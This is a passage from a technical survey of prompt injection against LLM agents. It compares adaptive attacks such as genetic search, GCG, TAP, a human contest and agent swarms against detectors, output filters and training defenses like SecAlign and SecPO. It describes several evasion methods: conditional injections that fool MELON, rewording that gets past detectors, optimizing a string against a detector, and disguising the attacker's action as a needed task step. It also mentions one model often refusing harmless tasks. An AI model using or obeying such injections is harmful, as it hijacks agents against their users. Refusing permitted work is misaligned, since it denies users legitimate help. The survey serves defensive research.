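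A search given no information about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues then gave the search full details of the paper and the code. It soon found a conditional strategy, in which the planted text tells any system that is only summarizing it to ignore the injected instructions. The second run then showed no sign of the attack, and the success rate rose to 95%.

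### Judging the text instead of the action

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these defenses fail for the same reason. Each judges whether the incoming text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker controls that text. None checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can therefore keep the same goal and change the wording until the injection gets past the defense. For example, a command rewritten as a noun phrase got past a detector. Another injection passed a secret-key check by telling the model to complete its usual security routine first.

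This explanation favors the defense that He and colleagues propose, which makes the agent reason about the user's task before it acts. But it fits the examples from Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers had no stake in that defense.

He and colleagues also re-tested seven defenses on two small models, with a milder result. On Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by only 11.5 points. Both increases may be overstated, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that He and colleagues had picked as vulnerable.

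This confirms that fixed attacks overstate robustness, but it doesn't show that adaptive attackers almost always win. It is unclear why the gap was so much smaller. A smaller budget may not be the reason, because one of the six adaptive attacks was a genetic search with the same default settings that Nasr and colleagues used. Small models may not be capable enough to carry out some of the attacker's tasks.

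### People against the search program

For the human part of the study, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text. Longer injections scored lower, and whoever found the shortest working injection for a challenge won $200, which kept people looking for new ideas after the first success.

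Nasr and colleagues report that entrants beat every challenge. The researchers collected 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt repetition and 69 on MELON. But success rates per submission were far lower. The table gives these rates for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, on the task chosen for each defense.

| Defense | Without the defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
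| Spotlighting | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Repeated user request | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Protect AI detector | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| MELON | 2.7% | 0.3% |

Attacks succeeded more often with three of the five defenses than without them. The defenses probably didn't make the model weaker. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or the same people may have attacked the defended version after practicing on the undefended one. Only MELON clearly made this model harder for entrants to attack. For some other pairings of defense and model, the published success rate is 0.0%. If entrants broke every challenge in those pairings, their successes must have been rare enough for the rate to round to zero.

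Human attackers and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the program succeeded on 69%. That comparison sets the combined efforts of up to several hundred people against a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The contest shows that a crowd finds weaknesses that one automated run misses, but it is weak evidence that a typical expert beats the program.

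### Earlier attacks with gradients

Some of these results had a precedent. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight simpler defenses on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. They assumed the attacker could read the weights of both the agent and the defense, and ran each attack on 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark.

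Against a detector, they optimized one string for two aims at once:

L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, L_detect is low when the detector is likely to label the text harmless, and α sets the balance between them. Carlini and Wagner had earlier attacked image detectors in a similar way. A fine-tuned detector caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

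Another defense paraphrases incoming text, which normally destroys an optimized string. Zhan and colleagues first found a string that hijacked the agent, then searched for a second string that made the paraphrasing model output the first one unchanged, along with the command. They attacked a perplexity filter with AutoDAN, which builds readable text one token at a time, and the filter caught 1% of the results. They had set the filter's threshold high enough to let every original injection pass, so a stricter filter might have done better.

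Every adapted attack succeeded in more than half of the cases. On Llama3-8B, plain injections had succeeded in only 9% of cases even with no defense, so much of the increase on that model comes from a generally stronger attack and only part from getting around the defense. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how much the defenses disrupted normal use.

### The output filter that held

One defense did survive a long adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets, such as an access token, in a system prompt. An attacking model tried to extract them by talking to the defended model. The attacker was the user, so the test resembles a jailbreak more than an injection hidden in an email. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, was both the attacking and the defended model.

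The attacking model sent ten messages per round, kept the five best and rewrote them, and also tried strategies it had used little. Deep and colleagues compared nine configurations, one of them without any defense. After 25 rounds most of the defenses looked good, with only minor leaks. In longer campaigns, all the defenses tested singly failed except one:

| Defense | Round of the first critical leak |
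|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. It leaked nothing in repeated runs, alone or with the other defenses. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in these runs, although six runs of 5,000 would total 30,000.

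The filter could withstand attacks because the developer knew the secrets in advance and could give it a short list of strings to look for. Persuasion cannot change the result of a string comparison. Filters that screen incoming text have no such list, since an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways.

But the perfect score was close to guaranteed, because almost anything Deep and colleagues would have counted as a leak was something the filter blocks. They measured leaks by searching the responses for the same secrets and other text from the system prompt. If the model had written a secret backwards or in code, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, and they recommend its product in the paper.

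Without the output filter, the other defenses combined did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 extracted some text, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30. So this combination didn't leak a complete secret either, at least not in plain text.

A filter has nothing comparable to look for in most prompt injections. A payment to the attacker's account contains no secret, and the account number may be new. If the user is willing to keep a list of approved accounts, program code could still block payments to any others.

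### Was the attacker too strong?

Few real attackers get 800 tries with access to the agent's full response after each one and a detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how much effort it takes to break them. Testers in computer security usually assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. A defense may rely on attacks needing too much computation, as encryption does, but one that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in a day doesn't meet that standard.

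The complaint about the number of tries is weak for Gemini. The median successful search took 13 queries without a defense and between 14 and 46 with one, depending on the defense. A limit on attempts would matter more for GPT-5 Mini, where the medians ranged from 38 to 110 and many searches failed.

Feedback to the attacker is a more serious issue. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first try and in 8.3% to 19.0% when they could revise their attack over 15 rounds. Most of the tested defenses are public, so many attackers could get this feedback by rehearsing on their own copy. A company that keeps its filter private and blocks repeated trials may get more protection from it than the published results imply.

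The twelve defenses were mostly tested individually, whereas a careful developer would use several. Nasr and colleagues argue that adding detectors doesn't solve the problem, though they recommend them as one layer that stops unskilled attackers. They also tested each outside defense on top of Meta-SecAlign. The search succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign alone, 99% with Spotlighting added, 84% with MELON and 64% with PIGuard, so a second layer helped somewhat in the best case. The experiment by Deep and colleagues suggests that larger combinations may help more, though it used a different kind of attack.

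They left out one family of defenses, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios an injection cannot succeed against such an agent, because the text arrives too late to change the plan. These defenses suit only some tasks, and testing them properly would require tasks where the right action depends on the untrusted text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing defenses that control an agent's actions. The attacker would know the rules, forge the labels that show where data came from, and try to persuade users to approve a harmful step.

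### What a convincing test requires

Nasr and colleagues compare their work to computer security, where fully automatic attacks dominate only when the search is simple, as in guessing passwords. Prompt injection has no standard test like AutoAttack, so an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken" after a serious attempt.

They therefore advise designers to attack their own defense by hand, since designers know its weak points best, and to release code that outsiders can easily experiment with. Human testers should know which defenses are in place. Designers should also avoid tuning a defense to the published attacks, because that would turn those attacks into another static benchmark.

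A failed attack needs as much scrutiny as a successful one. *RAISED* (2026) tests a defense with PISmith, a trained attacker from Yin and colleagues. For most combinations of model and defense, the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper doesn't present these failures as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best one alone. Their results also show that averages can hide a serious weakness. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded in 60% of attempts on Opus and 7% on GPT-5.4.

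Newer benchmarks include some adaptive attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) has a version in which one model analyzes why an injection on a web page failed and another rewrites it, repeating until the injection works or the budget runs out. The definition of success is fixed before the first attempt.

### Defenses that claim to survive

Several newer defenses have been tested against adaptive attacks by their own designers. He and colleagues report that their defense, RETA, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10% on two small models, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75%. In *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) make a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow and then check whether any came from untrusted text. In one web-browsing test, this cut the success rate of PAIR, the jailbreak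 method that rewrites its prompts after each reply, from 100% to 8.5%.

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a program that keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's question and consistent with each other, instead of looking for attacks. Fixed attacks succeeded in at most 3.31% of cases. The designers then wrote an attack that planted two injections on the same topic as the document, which succeeded in 4.76% of cases with short documents and 23.20% with long ones. A rate of 23% against an attack the designers devised themselves is not reassuring, but the other defenses they tried either let more attacks through or made the model useless.

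None of these figures comes from an outside attacker, and Data Sentinel's designers also got good results against adaptive attacks. Outside testing is also hard to arrange. *CoER* (2026), which trains an attacker to improve its defense, recommends releasing the models and generated attacks only with safeguards, because others could misuse them. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that most strong attackers remain unpublished for this reason. The one open attack program they could run, Prompt Siren, succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on a Gemini model with its outside defenses switched on.

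Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker from 16 cooperating agents that share notes and copy each other's best attempts. They tested it on 100 new scenarios where the attacker tries to trigger a harmless but irrelevant tool call. They chose harmless goals because a model can mistake an injection for a command but still refuse it because it is dangerous, which makes the model look better at telling commands from data than it is.

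Without outside defenses, attacks succeeded against the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within the full budget of up to 320. They succeeded against three open models in 99% of scenarios. Argon's result depended heavily on the attacker. The 13% came from using Argon to attack itself. When the older Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attacking agents, Argon resisted at least 99% of the attacks within 150 queries.

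## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon without outside defenses, so its resistance came from the model itself. *SecPO* notes that large developers keep their most expensive methods for training this resistance private. But academic researchers have published a series of methods, each of which changes the training loss, the attacks used in training, or both. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner of UC Berkeley co-wrote all the papers discussed here except *LocalAlign* and the two that test or attack these defenses.

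### A separate slot for data

Telephone exchanges once had a similar weakness. They took commands over the same line that carried the call, so a caller could make free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone on a toy whistle. Phone companies moved the commands to a separate channel, and database programmers later stopped a similar attack by separating commands from data. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to do the same for language models.

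In StruQ, a program in front of the model places the developer's prompt and the untrusted data in separate slots, marks the slots with reserved tokens, and deletes text in the data that could pass for those tokens. An attacker therefore can't close the data slot, add a fake answer and start a new instruction.

A database keeps commands and data apart by design, but a language model has to learn the difference. Chen and colleagues started from a model that couldn't yet follow instructions and trained it on normal examples mixed with examples that had an extra instruction in the data. If x is an input with an injection and y_w is the answer to the developer's prompt alone, the loss is:

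L = −log p(y_w | x)

On a Llama model, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to under 2%. It cut the success rate of TAP, the tree search, from 97% to 9%, but reduced that of GCG, the gradient search, only from 97% to 58%.

### Showing the model the wrong answer

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of this failure to the training loss, which raises the probability of the right answer but never uses the wrong one. This matters little for an image classifier with ten classes, because raising the probability of one class lowers that of the others. But a language model can produce so many different texts that the answer to the injection may stay likely even as the right answer becomes more likely.

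SecAlign therefore uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers normally use to fit a model to people's preferences. Each example contains an injected input x, the answer to the user y_w, and the answer to the injection y_l. The loss is:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The first fraction is above 1 if the answer to the user has become more likely since training began, and the second is above 1 if the answer to the injection has. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss is low when the likelihood of the first answer has grown by a much larger factor than that of the second. With a smaller β, the difference has to be larger before the loss levels off. Comparing against the frozen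 copy should keep the model from drifting and losing its ordinary skills. Nobody has to label these preferences by hand, because the answer to the user is always the better one.

Chen and colleagues trained their models on only two simple attacks, a bare instruction and an instruction placed after a fake answer. In their tests, handwritten attacks then never succeeded. Optimized attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, at most a quarter of their success rate against StruQ.

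*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) keeps this loss but changes the training examples. It varies the position of the injection, because if the injection always comes at the end, the model may just learn to ignore the last sentence, as Jia and Liang's reading model apparently did. It also uses the undefended model to generate both answers, y_w from the user's task with clean data and y_l from the injected task alone. Both answers are then in the model's own style, so training changes little besides which task the model performs.

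*May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on breaking fine-tuned defenses, reports that SecAlign resists almost all GCG injections. But a genetic search by Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo from 2% to 96%. Human-written attacks also worked. In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign with hijacking attempts from the game Tensor Trust, which succeeded 43.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% on the same model without the defense. Penman was comparing Meta-SecAlign with his own defense, but he hadn't designed these attacks for the test.

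### Wrong answers that almost fit

In *LocalAlign*, Gong and colleagues argue that the wrong answers in Meta-SecAlign's training data are too easy to reject. Suppose a user asks for a true-or-false answer on whether a forecast is for a sunny day, and the correct answer is "True". The planted instruction asks for a multiplication, so the wrong answer is "98". The model can reject "98" just because it doesn't fit the user's question.

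LocalAlign plants a related question about the same forecast, such as whether to expect rain, so that the wrong answer is "False". The model first goes through Meta-SecAlign's training and then writes these injections itself, in one step each. Gong and colleagues also give more weight to the hardest examples by changing β:

zᵢ = (μ − mᵢ) / s, and βᵢ = β₀ · exp(tanh zᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of m in the training batch. With β₀ = 0.1, βᵢ stays between 0.04 and 0.27 and is largest when the wrong answer is most probable relative to the correct one. The tanh limits the influence of extreme examples. Without it, attacks on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, succeeded 27% of the time instead of 7%.

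With Meta-SecAlign, 45% of these attacks succeeded on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 97% of cases with no defense, 65% with Meta-SecAlign, and 25.5% with LocalAlign. These rates are averages over Qasper and another question-answering set.

Gong and colleagues say that LocalAlign lowers ordinary performance by at most about two points, but they compare it with Meta-SecAlign, which had already lowered performance. Without any defense, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning; with LocalAlign, it scored 49.4%. Llama fell from 80.3% to 73.9% on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows detailed instructions.

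LocalAlign also does little against false information. When attackers put wrong facts in the documents instead of commands, they succeeded 52.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% with no defense. Like the seller's false claim about a battery, this isn't prompt injection, but a user might not care about the distinction.

### A reference that obeys the attacker

Chen and colleagues find a fault in the DPO loss itself. It is easier to see if G stands for the gap between the two log-probabilities:

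G(x) = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ G_θ(x) − G_ref(x) ] )

The loss falls as the trained model's gap rises above that of the frozen copy. The frozen copy is undefended and its input contains an injection, so it often gives the attacker's answer a much higher probability than the intended one. The trained model can therefore lower the loss while still favoring the attacker's answer, as long as it does so less strongly than the frozen copy.

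An ideal model would respond to an injected text as if the injection weren't there. On clean text, it would respond exactly as the undefended model does. Nobody has such a model, but these two conditions determine its outputs:

π_ideal(y | x_inj) = π_ref(y | x_clean)

The right-hand side is easy to compute in training, because the researchers added the injection themselves and still have the clean text. Their new loss, SecPO (secure preference optimization), therefore differs from DPO only in what the frozen model reads:

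L_SecPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x_inj) / π_ref(y_w | x_clean)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x_inj) / π_ref(y_l | x_clean)] )

The invented log-probabilities below show the effect partway through training.

| Model and input | Answer to the user | Answer to the injection | Gap G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, injected text | −60 | −20 | −40 |
| Frozen model, clean text | −30 | −200 | 170 |
| Model in training, injected text | −45 | −35 | −10 |

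The model in training still assigns a higher probability to the attacker's answer. With β = 0.1, DPO nevertheless computes a margin of 0.1 × (−10 + 40) = 3 and a loss of only 0.05, down from 0.69 at the start. The frozen model assigns almost no probability to the attacker's answer when given the clean text, because nothing in that text asks for it. SecPO therefore computes a margin of 0.1 × (−10 − 170) = −18 and a loss of 18.

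For any single example, the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. The size is proportional to σ(−margin), which is about 0.05 for DPO here and almost 1 for SecPO. SecPO increases the gradient most for examples where the injection had most changed the original model's preference, so a higher learning rate, which scales every example's gradient equally, wouldn't have the same effect.

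Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and with SecPO, using the same examples in the same order. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the attacker's answer to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700. They also prove that SecPO leads to the ideal model's behavior plus a reward for secure answers if the preference labels follow a particular random pattern. They acknowledge that they haven't shown this for their fixed labels, so the experiments are better evidence for SecPO than the proof is.

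### 240 attempts per example

Meta-SecAlign's other weakness was its simple training attacks. Chen and colleagues replaced them with a search based on the jailbreak method PAIR. For each example, training works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary task with its data, and choose an instruction from another task as the injection.
2. Write eight versions of the injection from different templates, such as claims of authority, urgent requests and role play.
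3. Insert each version into the data and run the current version of the model on it.
4. Have a judge model score each response from 1 to 10 for how far it follows the injection, and suggest improvements.
5. Have an attacker model rewrite all eight versions, and repeat until there have been 30 rounds, or 240 attempts.
6. Train the model on the best-scoring injection with the SecPO loss, even if that injection failed.

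The training set has 19,157 examples, so one pass takes about 4.6 million attack attempts. This is feasible because the software attacks a batch of examples at once. Training Llama 3.1 8B took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. It also required paid access to two Gemini models that served as attacker and judge.

After about 30 of the roughly 75 weight updates, the search rarely found an injection that worked. The model might have become robust, or it might have learned to resist only this kind of search. Image networks trained on one-step attacks can end up resisting only those attacks, so it is essential to test the model on attacks that weren't used in training.

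Chen and colleagues trained their larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the injections already optimized against Llama instead of repeating the search. The training took 7 hours on 8 chips. Only the Llama run is therefore adversarial training in the usual sense, and they call the Qwen run, which needed less compute, "offline" adversarial training.

### Attacks left out of training

The main test used SEP, a benchmark that inserts an unrelated question or task into the data for an ordinary task. The genetic search and TAP had up to 800 attempts per example, and a newly trained PISmith attacker had ten. The table gives the percentage of examples in which at least one attempt succeeded. "DPO with search" means training with the old loss on the new, optimized injections.

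| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | DPO with search | SecPO with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic | 100.0 | 89.1 | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 100.0 | 84.6 | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 98.7 | 95.1 | 23.5 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic | 100.0 | 93.7 | 60.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 100.0 | 90.1 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 98.1 | 94.0 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

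Both changes helped. On Llama, most of the improvement came from the stronger training attacks. On Qwen, the new loss helped more than the stronger attacks did against the two search programs, perhaps because the borrowed injections were a poorer fit for that model.

The training examples contained no agents, but the resistance carried over to agents. On 80 AgentDojo cases, the genetic search broke the undefended Qwen model in 81.3%, Meta-SecAlign in 78.8% and SecPO in 8.8% (7 cases, 95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). It broke GPT-5.5 in 11.3%, which is too close to SecPO's rate to show which of the two is safer. The cases cover the office, Slack and travel settings but none of the banking tasks.

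In these AgentDojo tests, the agents built on all three versions of Qwen also used the prompt-repetition defense. The comparison among them is therefore fair, but the 8.8% isn't the result of training alone.

DTaP-Bench has fixed injections but covers more varied work, including medicine, finance and customer service. On 1,838 of its cases, attacks succeeded 45.9% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.6% against SecPO. In 481 of those cases, the attacker wanted something close to the user's own task, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis from an agent asked to diagnose a patient. These attacks succeeded more often, at 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign and 12.3% against SecPO, which supports Gong's claim that injections close to the user's task are harder to resist. SecPO still did better than Meta-SecAlign on these cases without being trained on them specifically.

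### Compared with adversarial training for images

SecPO follows the same plan as Mądry's method, but its attacker increases a judge's score, whereas PGD, the attacker in Mądry's method, increases the same loss that training reduces. An injection with a high score may not be the one with the highest loss.

Chen and colleagues tried a closer copy of PGD. They added ten artificial embeddings to each injection and adjusted them with five or ten gradient steps, since embeddings can change in small amounts. None of the six versions beat training on fixed text. Simple attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after ordinary DPO training, and in one version accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 46.7% to 25.9%. Training on arbitrary embeddings protects against inputs that attackers can't send, because they can plant only text.

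Searching over text takes a lot of compute. SecPO used 288 GPU-hours, not counting the paid models, which is nearly 60 times what Gong and colleagues needed for ordinary fine-tuning on slightly older chips. For images, adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as ordinary training. Still, SecPO needed less than a hundredth of the time that Gong and colleagues estimated for training with GCG.

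Adversarial training can also help a defense that leaves the language model unchanged. Penman adds small networks that mark untrusted text inside the model, where an attacker can't forge or remove the mark. Adversarial training of these networks reduced GCG's success rate against the defense from 72% to 14% on 50 cases.

Training against prompt injection differs most from training robust image classifiers in its effect on ordinary performance. Robust CIFAR-10 models are 7.6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on normal images, depending on the comparison. With SecPO, average scores on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following rose from 46.9% to 47.5% for Llama and from 88.9% to 89.1% for Qwen. These results fit the idea that a language model, unlike an image network, can stop using its misleading cue without losing useful information.

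SecPO also hasn't made Qwen ignore facts in the data. In one test, a user asks an agent to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and buy another pair if the rating is below 4.0. The agent has to read the rating in a tool's output and act on it. Qwen trained with SecPO did so, and it completed 43 of 60 such tasks, the same number as the undefended model. Claude Opus 5 completed 42, partly because it often refused harmless tasks.

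But these tests leave out some tasks where the model would likely do worse, such as obeying a user who says "do what Anna asks in her last email". Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to follow instructions in data only when the user has authorized them.

SecPO might teach a model to ignore some legitimate requests, as Meta-SecAlign apparently did. Chen and colleagues found no loss of answer quality on SEP from Meta-SecAlign, but Penman measured how often the model answered an extra question when it appeared in the trusted instructions. On 300 examples, Meta-SecAlign answered it in 78.7% of cases and the undefended model in 91.3%.

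The best image classifier fails on about a quarter of attacked images. This failure rate isn't comparable with SecPO's, because PGD searches the norm ball far more thoroughly than 800 attempts can search the possible emails. Chen and colleagues examined the 7 successful AgentDojo attacks and 140 from DTaP-Bench, and found that many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a project's README file listed a new program with an outdated hash function as a requirement for the tests. The agent fixed the user's problem, then wrote and ran the insecure program too. In 75 of the 140 DTaP-Bench cases, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to look further.

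### How far to trust the SecPO results

SecPO's main tests assume that the attacker can't read the weights, which is generous for a model that anyone can download. The smaller white-box test on Llama is fairly reassuring. GCG succeeded 5.8% of the time, and an attack that imitates the reserved markers succeeded 10.6% of the time. Against the imitation attack, SecPO did no better than DPO with the same training attacks (9.7%), so the new loss doesn't help against every attack.

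The agent also has to receive correct trust labels. In DTaP-Bench, Chen and colleagues put everything an attacker could have changed in the untrusted slot, including tool descriptions. A company that treats its tool descriptions as trusted would get no protection from this training if an attacker changed one.

The SecPO experiments switched off Qwen's reasoning in both training and testing. Many agents reason before they act, and forged reasoning was the most successful strategy in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Some evidence about defending models with reasoning on comes from SecOPD, a separate training method for reasoning models. When SecOPD used SecPO's optimized injections instead of its own, it reduced the success rate of DTaP-Bench attacks on Qwen from 48.4% to 15.5% with reasoning on. This is a large improvement, but 15.5% is still about twice SecPO's rate with reasoning off.

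TAP and the genetic search work much like PAIR, so the injections they write may not differ much from those used in training. No human attackers tested the model, even though a crowd had broken every scenario in the earlier contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. The 8.8% figure also applies only when Gemini 2.5 Pro is the attacker, and Argon's results show how much a better attacking model can matter.

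The seven successful searches against SecPO on AgentDojo took a median of 96 queries and $13.20, compared with 53 queries and $2.56 for Meta-SecAlign. Either cost is small for an attacker who hopes to redirect a large payment. SecPO helps more by making most searches fail, as the other 73 found no working attack in 800 attempts.

SecPO's designers ran all of these tests themselves. The designers of StruQ and SecAlign also tested their own defenses, and their good results didn't last. SecPO's evaluation is stronger than those earlier ones because it includes the genetic search that had broken its designers' previous defense. The code for that search wasn't public, so SecPO's designers rebuilt it, and an author of the original attack confirmed their version. Chawin Sitawarin, one of SecPO's authors, had also worked on that attack.

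No outside team seems to have published an attack on SecPO yet, but the paper only dates from October 2026. Chen and colleagues have released the trained models, the optimized injections and their version of the genetic search. A full run on the 80 AgentDojo cases costs less than $200 with cheaper attacker and judge models than the ones they used for their own figures.

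## Whether defenses carry over to unseen attacks

A defense may stop one kind of unseen attack and fail against another. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with SecPO, their preference-training method, resisted attacks from several search programs they had left out of training. But the injections those programs produce may be much like the ones in the training set.

### What "unseen" can mean

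| What is new | How to build the test |
|---|---|
| Wording | Collect attacks from one source, train on some and test on the rest |
| Strategy | Sort attacks by strategy, and leave every example of one strategy out of training |
| Search method | Train on attacks from one program, then run a different program against the finished model |
| Task | Train on some user tasks, attacker goals and tools, and test on others |
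| Input channel | Train on injections in one kind of source, such as web pages, and test on another, such as images |

The wording test is the easiest to pass, because a random split usually puts near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test sets. The strategy test is harder to build, since someone has to decide when two attacks use the same strategy. For a new search method, the tester has to run the search against the defended model. Replaying injections that the search found on an older model only shows whether those injections transfer.

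Tests of new channels are less common. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that evaluates an attacker instead of a defender. The attacker trained on injections in web-browsing results, then was tested on new goals with injections in the outputs of other functions. OpenAI's later attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), also trains on a different channel, as some exercises let it submit its injection only as a rendered image.

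A test that changes several things at once can show that a defense fails but not why. Jia and Liang moved their misleading sentence and changed its fake answers in the same test, so either change could have caused the drop in the reading model's score.

### Resisting one kind of image change

By 2019, image researchers had found that training a classifier against one attack may not protect it from others. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by up to 4 brightness levels per pixel value. The network classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between that attack and a small rotation and shift. It fell to 16.4% when the second option was instead an attack that limits only the sum of all changes, and so can alter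 a few pixels a lot.

Tramèr and Boneh argue that resisting different attacks can require different features. Suppose each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature averages 0.02 in the label's direction, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The sum of the weak features averages 200 in that direction with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

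An attacker who can change every value by 0.04 can shift this sum by 400, which reverses its sign, but can hardly affect the strong feature. An attacker whose changes can add up to at most 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can shift the sum by at most 2. A classifier is therefore open to the first attack if it relies on the sum, and to the second if it relies on the strong feature. Tramèr and Boneh prove that on data of this kind no classifier does better than guessing when its accuracy is averaged over both attacks.

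Training on both attacks raised accuracy on real photographs to 65.7% when the attacker could choose between pixel changes and rotations, and to 61.1% when the choice was between the two kinds of pixel change. But accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% when the attacker combined a weaker rotation with weaker pixel changes, because the network had only trained on them separately. The proof does not cover text, but someone writing an injection can combine familiar strategies just as freely.

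### How Google hardened Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections. Google first used three search methods to find successful injections. One was TAP. In another, actor-critic, one model proposes an injection and a second suggests improvements, using the target's probability of making the attacker's tool call. The third, beam search, adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability. A language model then turned the successful injections into thousands more.

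Each training example paired an attack with a safe response. To get these responses, the team ran the model with an added warning about private data and discarded any response that still obeyed the attacker.

In the main test, the attacker tried to steal a passport number from the user's conversation. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The searches ran directly against each model, and the table gives the percentage of held-out conversations in which the best injection from each search worked.

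| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email, beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar, actor-critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, beam search | 98.6 | 0 |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points on both the email and calendar tools. Beam search accounts for much of that drop, so the average overstates how well the protection carried over to the calendar. TAP, which writes readable text, lost almost half its success rate on email but only about 5 percentage points on the calendar. All three search methods had also supplied attacks for training, so none of them was new to the model.

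Shi and colleagues had first tried injections optimized against Gemini 2.0, in 1,799 prompts that used five tools left out of training. These injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on the new model. The team acknowledges that it would have overestimated the new model's robustness if it had not also searched for new injections against that model.

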